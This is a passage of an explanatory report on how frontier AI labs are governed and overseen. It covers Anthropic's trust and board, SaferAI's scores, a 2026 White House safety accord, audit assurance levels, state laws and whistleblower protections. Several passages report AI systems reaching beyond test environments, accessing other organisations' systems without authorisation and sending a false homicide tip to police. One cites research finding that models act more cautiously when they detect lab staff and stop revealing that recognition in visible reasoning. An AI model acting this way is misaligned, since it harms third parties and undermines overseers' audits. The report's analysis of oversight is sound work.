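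If the trustees thought a new model was too dangerous to release, they couldn't forbid its release, because the prospectus gives them no authority over daily management and strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They would have to persuade the four directors they had chosen, or replace them. Those four could then outvote the other three and instruct or dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. This might work against a chief executive who had been careless for months, but it looks slow for a release planned for next week. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had not seen any explicit requirement that such release decisions go to the board.

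The trust does get advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that this notice gives the trust time to act through its directors.

The same post shows a more basic weakness. In early October 2026, the trust lacked a board majority because one of its four seats had been empty since May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. If the board had split along those lines, Amodei, the chief executive, could have broken the tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The trustees could have restored the trust's majority at any time by filling the seat.

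Outsiders also disagree about whether the trust can be overruled. An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, warned that stockholders could apparently override or even abolish it. The post by loops found nothing in Anthropic's charter that would let them do so without the trust's consent, and concluded that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. Mowshowitz (2026) read the prospectus and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust is a check on outside investors more than on Anthropic's leaders and staff, the same groups that defeated the board at OpenAI.

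*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the outside lawyers who designed the trust, described it as a group of experts in AI and ethics. In October 2026 the four trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. They have plenty of experience running or advising institutions, but none made their name in AI research. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

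Much the same applies to the board's safety and risk committee. Its two members in October were the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL. Because the trust controls the board, Nasdaq's rules also exempt Anthropic from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee.

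OpenAI's committee can stop a particular model, but most directors outside the committee have ties to the commercial company. Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake and can act only by changing or persuading the board. A lab could combine the two approaches by giving a committee of trust-appointed directors explicit power to halt releases.

### Who can go to court over the mission?

If directors or trustees neglect a lab's mission, someone else may have standing, which is the legal right to sue them. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* sets out who has standing under each legal form.

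| Legal form | Example | Who can sue | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit | OpenAI Foundation | its directors and the state attorney general | the public can't sue, and in Delaware neither can donors |
| Purpose trust | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Anthropic, and groups of stockholders with large enough, long-held stakes | they have little reason to sue trustees who are too lax |
| Public benefit corporation | Anthropic, OpenAI's business | shareholders with at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth | people whom the company harms can't sue over its mission |

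Shareholders of a PBC would also struggle to win in court. Courts rarely second-guess business decisions that directors make carefully and without a conflict of interest, and they extend this deference to how directors balance profit against the public purpose. A board that gave safety very little weight could probably defend itself by showing that it had considered safety.

Of everyone in the table, only the attorney general neither works for the lab nor invests in it. OpenAI had to satisfy two attorneys general before it could restructure. They had this power because OpenAI was founded as a nonprofit, and a lab founded as an ordinary company would not have faced such a review. However, an attorney general is better placed to set conditions on a restructuring than to judge whether a new model is safe.

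### Are these structures worth having?

Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that their different legal forms make little difference. She argues that all three claim to serve humanity, need enormous amounts of capital, and resolve conflicts in favour of their financial interests. The need for capital does explain why OpenAI kept moving away from its original nonprofit form. But her conclusion seems too strong. OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 slowed it in a close race, even if it also had commercial reasons to prevent another break-in.

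In a paper whose abstract appeared on LexBlog, Harvard scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter argue that labs take investors' money and then let self-appointed guardians decide how much profit to give up. They found only one precedent, the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, Unilever accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could override it to protect the brand's social mission. Fried and Reiter think those directors harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their purpose. The case is a useful warning about guardians who answer to nobody, but a single example from another industry is weak evidence about AI labs.

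Foundation-owned companies, which are more common in Europe, provide better evidence. Research summarised in *Amoral Drift* found that they do relatively well financially, and scholars think they are better able to resist short-term pressure for profit. They seem to do best when the foundation's directors keep some distance from the company's management but still feel like its owners. OpenAI's overlapping boards make that distance harder to keep, while Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, which makes it harder for them to feel like owners.

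The best defence of these structures is that they give cautious directors room to act. Hart and Zingales observed that directors tend to believe they have a duty to maximise shareholder value, even where the law gives them more freedom. A PBC's charter explicitly allows them to put safety first, and a trust or foundation that appoints them can keep investors from removing them for it. These structures won't make careless directors cautious, and they are hard to enforce, but they are worth keeping because cautious directors would face more pressure in an ordinary company.

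These safeguards do little about pressure from staff, which defeated OpenAI's board. *Amoral Drift* therefore suggests changing how labs pay employees. Employees could receive more shares if the lab met safety goals and fewer if it had accidents, with an outside body such as Anthropic's trust judging the results. Labs could also borrow from investors who care about the mission and pay staff more in cash, though few such investors could lend as much as a lab needs.

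Linking pay to safety has its own problems. Safety is hard to measure, and whoever measures it would have great influence over everyone's income. Share awards of this kind also usually pay out after three years. That could discourage a team from rushing out a model with obvious flaws, but researchers will have received their money long before a slower danger appears.

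## Which safeguards have labs adopted, and who checks them?

In 2023, Schuett and colleagues found no public sign that any lab had a board risk committee, a chief risk officer or an internal audit team. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have set up board safety committees, and Anthropic has assigned an executive to oversee its safety policy, but labs have made the least progress on internal audit.

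The fullest comparison is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, for which staff at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, read 12 companies' published policies. The table draws on their findings for six labs and adds Anthropic's board committee, which did not appear in the policy they read.

| Lab | Board committee | Senior risk executive | Internal audit | Outside review |
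|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | safety and risk committee | Responsible Scaling Officer | compliance reviews, but no audit team | roughly yearly check of procedures |
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee | none | none | tests of security and safeguards |
| Microsoft | none | Chief Responsible AI Officer, with unclear duties | company-wide internal audit | no firm commitment |
| Google DeepMind | unnamed "governance bodies" | none | reviews by an unnamed body | optional |
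| Meta | none | none | none | optional |
| xAI | none | none | reviews its own compliance | optional |

"None" means that the policy doesn't describe such a safeguard, though the lab may have one it hasn't published. Some entries are also weaker than they look. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer both oversees the policy and approves training and release decisions, so SaferAI could not tell whether this person makes the risky decisions or challenges them. In the three lines model, different people do these jobs. Anthropic's outside reviewers check whether staff followed the procedures, not whether the procedures made the model safe, and Microsoft's auditors may be similarly limited.

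Google DeepMind's policy has become less specific about who can review decisions. An earlier version named three councils, but the next version referred only to an "appropriate governance function".

Few labs had published much about emergencies either. The chip company Nvidia, which also builds models, went furthest by committing to regular safety drills. Anthropic promised to develop procedures for incidents, including pausing training, while xAI listed possible responses but kept discretion over each one. Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft had published little or nothing on the subject. OpenAI's emergency-stop rules date from 2026, after the assessment.

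### How do outsiders grade risk governance?

SaferAI also scored each policy from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria. The risk governance criteria cover decision-making, audit, board oversight, risk culture and openness with the public. Anthropic scored 49% on governance, OpenAI 35%, Microsoft 25%, xAI 16%, Meta 15% and Google DeepMind 12%. The median for all 12 companies was 20%.

A company that copied the best existing practice on every governance criterion would have scored 75%. The gap between this score and the median was wider for governance than for any other part of risk management. SaferAI suggests that labs could close much of this gap now because they can copy how banks and nuclear operators use risk committees and auditors, whereas nobody yet knows how to measure some AI risks.

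Part of the 75% comes from companies with less at stake, though. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, scored 90% for promising annual external audits, but it may find such promises easier to make because it faces less pressure to keep them. SaferAI disclosed that it helped write G42's policy.

These scores measure what companies have written down, so a careful lab scores badly if its policy is vague, and a lab can score well even if it breaks its detailed promises. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without the usual report on its test results, despite having committed to share them. The scores also go out of date. SaferAI graded Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026 with one that no longer promised to pause unilaterally.

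The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes the AI Safety Index, which covers more than safety policies. SaferAI describes an edition with 33 indicators in six areas. The index ranked Google DeepMind above Meta, while SaferAI put Meta one point ahead overall, largely because Meta's written commitments were firmer. No company got more than a C+ in the index's December 2025 edition. The index relies heavily on public documents and companies' own answers to a questionnaire, so it can't replace an inspection.

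### What six companies promised the White House

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was the main author, according to *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch at which the others agreed the text, but their companies did not sign.

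The accord set no penalties and, at first, no deadlines. On 3 December, the companies met the government's AI task force and agreed to the deadlines below. The deadlines come from *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026), and the terms come from the text quoted in *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026).

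| Safeguard | What each company promised | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | monitor models in training and use, and keep them from hacking other systems | roadmap by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | form it by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | assess the controls independently | hire one by 31 December 2026 |
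| Independent board committee | receive reports from these groups and make sure staff fix problems | "aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |
| Emergency plan | nothing | none |

The board committee is the clearest match with what experts recommended in 2023. It would hear directly from internal and external auditors. But the four commitments don't define "independent" or give the committee power to stop a release. OpenAI's committee already has that power, so the accord calls for a weaker committee than OpenAI has now. The deadline is also loosely worded. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying companies "will aim" to hold the meeting.

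The internal team could become a real internal audit team, or it could be an existing safety group with a new name. Internal audit must be independent of senior executives, but the four commitments don't require this of the internal team.

The lack of an emergency plan is surprising, because nearly all respondents to the GovAI survey wanted one and three of the six signatories had recently disclosed that their models had reached beyond their test environments. Anthropic alone had reported four cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies did promise to fix the problems they find, but that doesn't establish who can shut down a model in an emergency.

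### Can companies police themselves?

President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for "self-policing", but an obvious objection is that nothing happens to a company that ignores it. In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned putting so much faith in self-policing after the hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who also spoke to reporters around the signing, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between labs would reduce the risks.

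In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken shortly before the voluntary safety pact was signed, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

Defenders of the accord see it as a first step. Zuckerberg told reporters that "this is a start" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete. His remark suggests a better argument for self-regulation, which is that companies can change their own rules faster than Congress can change a law. Londono (2026), at the libertarian Cato Institute, called the accord "in many ways a positive step" but noted that it left questions open (*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is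 an Innovative Solution*).

The December deadlines partly support the defenders' case, because they turned a vague promise into one that outsiders can partly check. By February 2027, anyone will be able to ask each company for its auditor's name and the date of its committee meeting, but it will be much harder to find out whether the auditor saw anything important.

The government has also begun to sound less hands-off. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the police in Philadelphia. The White House task force responded that reporting such incidents and repairing the harm was "not optional" (VandeHei and Allen, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). The task force's statement is not law, but its language is stronger than anything in the accord.

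### What would a serious external audit need?

The accord doesn't set qualifications for auditors, define independence, or address conflicts of interest. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) warns that two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. A firm might review controls it had helped to design. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would profit from stricter rules about who may audit, but the objection is sound, and anyone can confirm it by reading the four commitments.

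*Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper led by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, defines four AI Assurance Levels that distinguish shallow audits from deep ones. Higher levels require more time and access and rely less on the company's word. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that audit or test AI, so they have an interest in demand for this work.

| Level | Time and access | Can find | Would probably miss | Rough cost |
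|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | weeks to a few months; testing a model from outside, some documents | dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | months; some internal access to the model, decision records, staff interviews | carelessness, selectively reported results | hidden training runs, skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
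| 3, high | several years; full access to models, relevant staff and records | most concealment | very sophisticated deception | several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | continuous; inspections of hardware and buildings, several separate teams | deliberate deception, including small hidden runs | completely new ways to cheat | several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they thought level 3 was at best very difficult and level 4 infeasible.

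The accord calls for auditors to assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". A level 1 audit can't really establish that, because the auditor mostly accepts the company's description of its controls. At level 2, auditors repeat some of the company's tests and compare its written rules with records of actual decisions. They could find, for example, that managers had approved a release before the safety team finished its report. Assessing whether controls work as intended therefore seems to require at least a level 2 audit. The cost should not be a serious obstacle for companies of this size.

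The requirements for auditors' independence also become stricter at higher levels. Level 2 auditors should have other clients, disclose their terms, and wait before moving to or from jobs in the industry. At level 3, someone other than the audited company should pay them. Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the US body that oversees accounting firms.

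On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier labs. The evaluators would have the right to publish their findings and, at Anthropic, access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. Anthropic could redact sensitive material, but not findings that were merely unfavourable.

Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* cites experts who were wary of this plan. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thought auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff would find it hard to criticise them. He also said auditors need to question people more than they need documents, because getting a million files is as useless as getting none. Lilian Edwards, a law professor who also runs a consultancy, expected commercial and political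 motives to influence the redactions.

Deeper audits seem to require embedded auditors, since outsiders with brief access can't see how a lab makes decisions. The risk that embedded auditors will come to favor the lab is a reason to rotate them and have someone other than the lab pay them, rather than to keep them out.

Models may behave differently for auditors. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The average effects were small, but models gave more cautious answers to people they took for AI lab employees. Newer models no longer revealed in their visible reasoning that they had recognised the user. Even an honest audit could therefore produce an unrepresentative result.

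### What does the law require?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety policy that also covers models they use only internally. The policy must describe the governance practices that make sure staff follow it, but the law doesn't require a risk committee or an internal audit team. Companies can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of their own policies, though SaferAI says it is unclear what counts as a violation.

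Under the law, a lab risks a fine for skipping a yearly audit only if it has publicly promised one. This makes existing commitments more credible but may discourage labs from adding new ones.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the reasoning behind California's SB 53. Companies know most about the technology, so the law lets them design their own safeguards, while government bodies check their claims and gather evidence for later rules. According to the report, the state still needs stronger ways to evaluate models and better information about serious incidents. Some contributors to the report have since taken jobs at Anthropic and OpenAI.

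New York and Illinois have followed California's approach. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and later amendments brought it closer to California's SB 53. The RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents under SB 53.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes furthest on internal governance. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to divide responsibility for severe risks among four groups, an arrangement close to the three lines model. A body such as a board committee oversees risk management, and senior executives manage the risks in their own areas. Someone such as a chief risk officer supports and monitors those executives, and someone such as a head of internal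 audit provides assurance to the board.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains these rules, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories send their full safety policies to the EU's AI Office, so regulators may know about governance arrangements that SaferAI could not see.

### Can employees speak up?

Employees often learn of a problem before any auditor does, but OpenAI's exit agreements used to bar departing staff from criticising the company. Those who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. After the terms became public in May 2024, Altman apologised and OpenAI said it would not enforce them.

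The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many AI risks involve nothing illegal. They asked companies to drop agreements that bar criticism over risk-related concerns, to let employees raise such concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to protect employees who went public after other routes had failed.

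When SaferAI assessed Anthropic, the company's written policy met several of these demands. It let staff report violations anonymously, promised protection from retaliation, and sent complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to the board. It also ruled out non-disparagement terms that could stop people from raising safety concerns. SaferAI gave Anthropic 90% for this and Microsoft and xAI 75% each. It gave OpenAI 25% because OpenAI's policy mentioned whistleblowing but didn't promise protection from retaliation.

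A channel for complaints is of little use if managers ignore the complaints. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about model security months before the Hugging Face break-in, without effect. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to have an anonymous internal channel and to share the reports with their directors at least every quarter, so executives can't lawfully keep a warning from the board even if they disagree with it.

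SB 53 also forbids developers to punish or silence employees who report a serious danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. These protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who discovers a problem may not qualify. They also don't cover going to the press, which the 2024 letter proposed protecting as a last resort.
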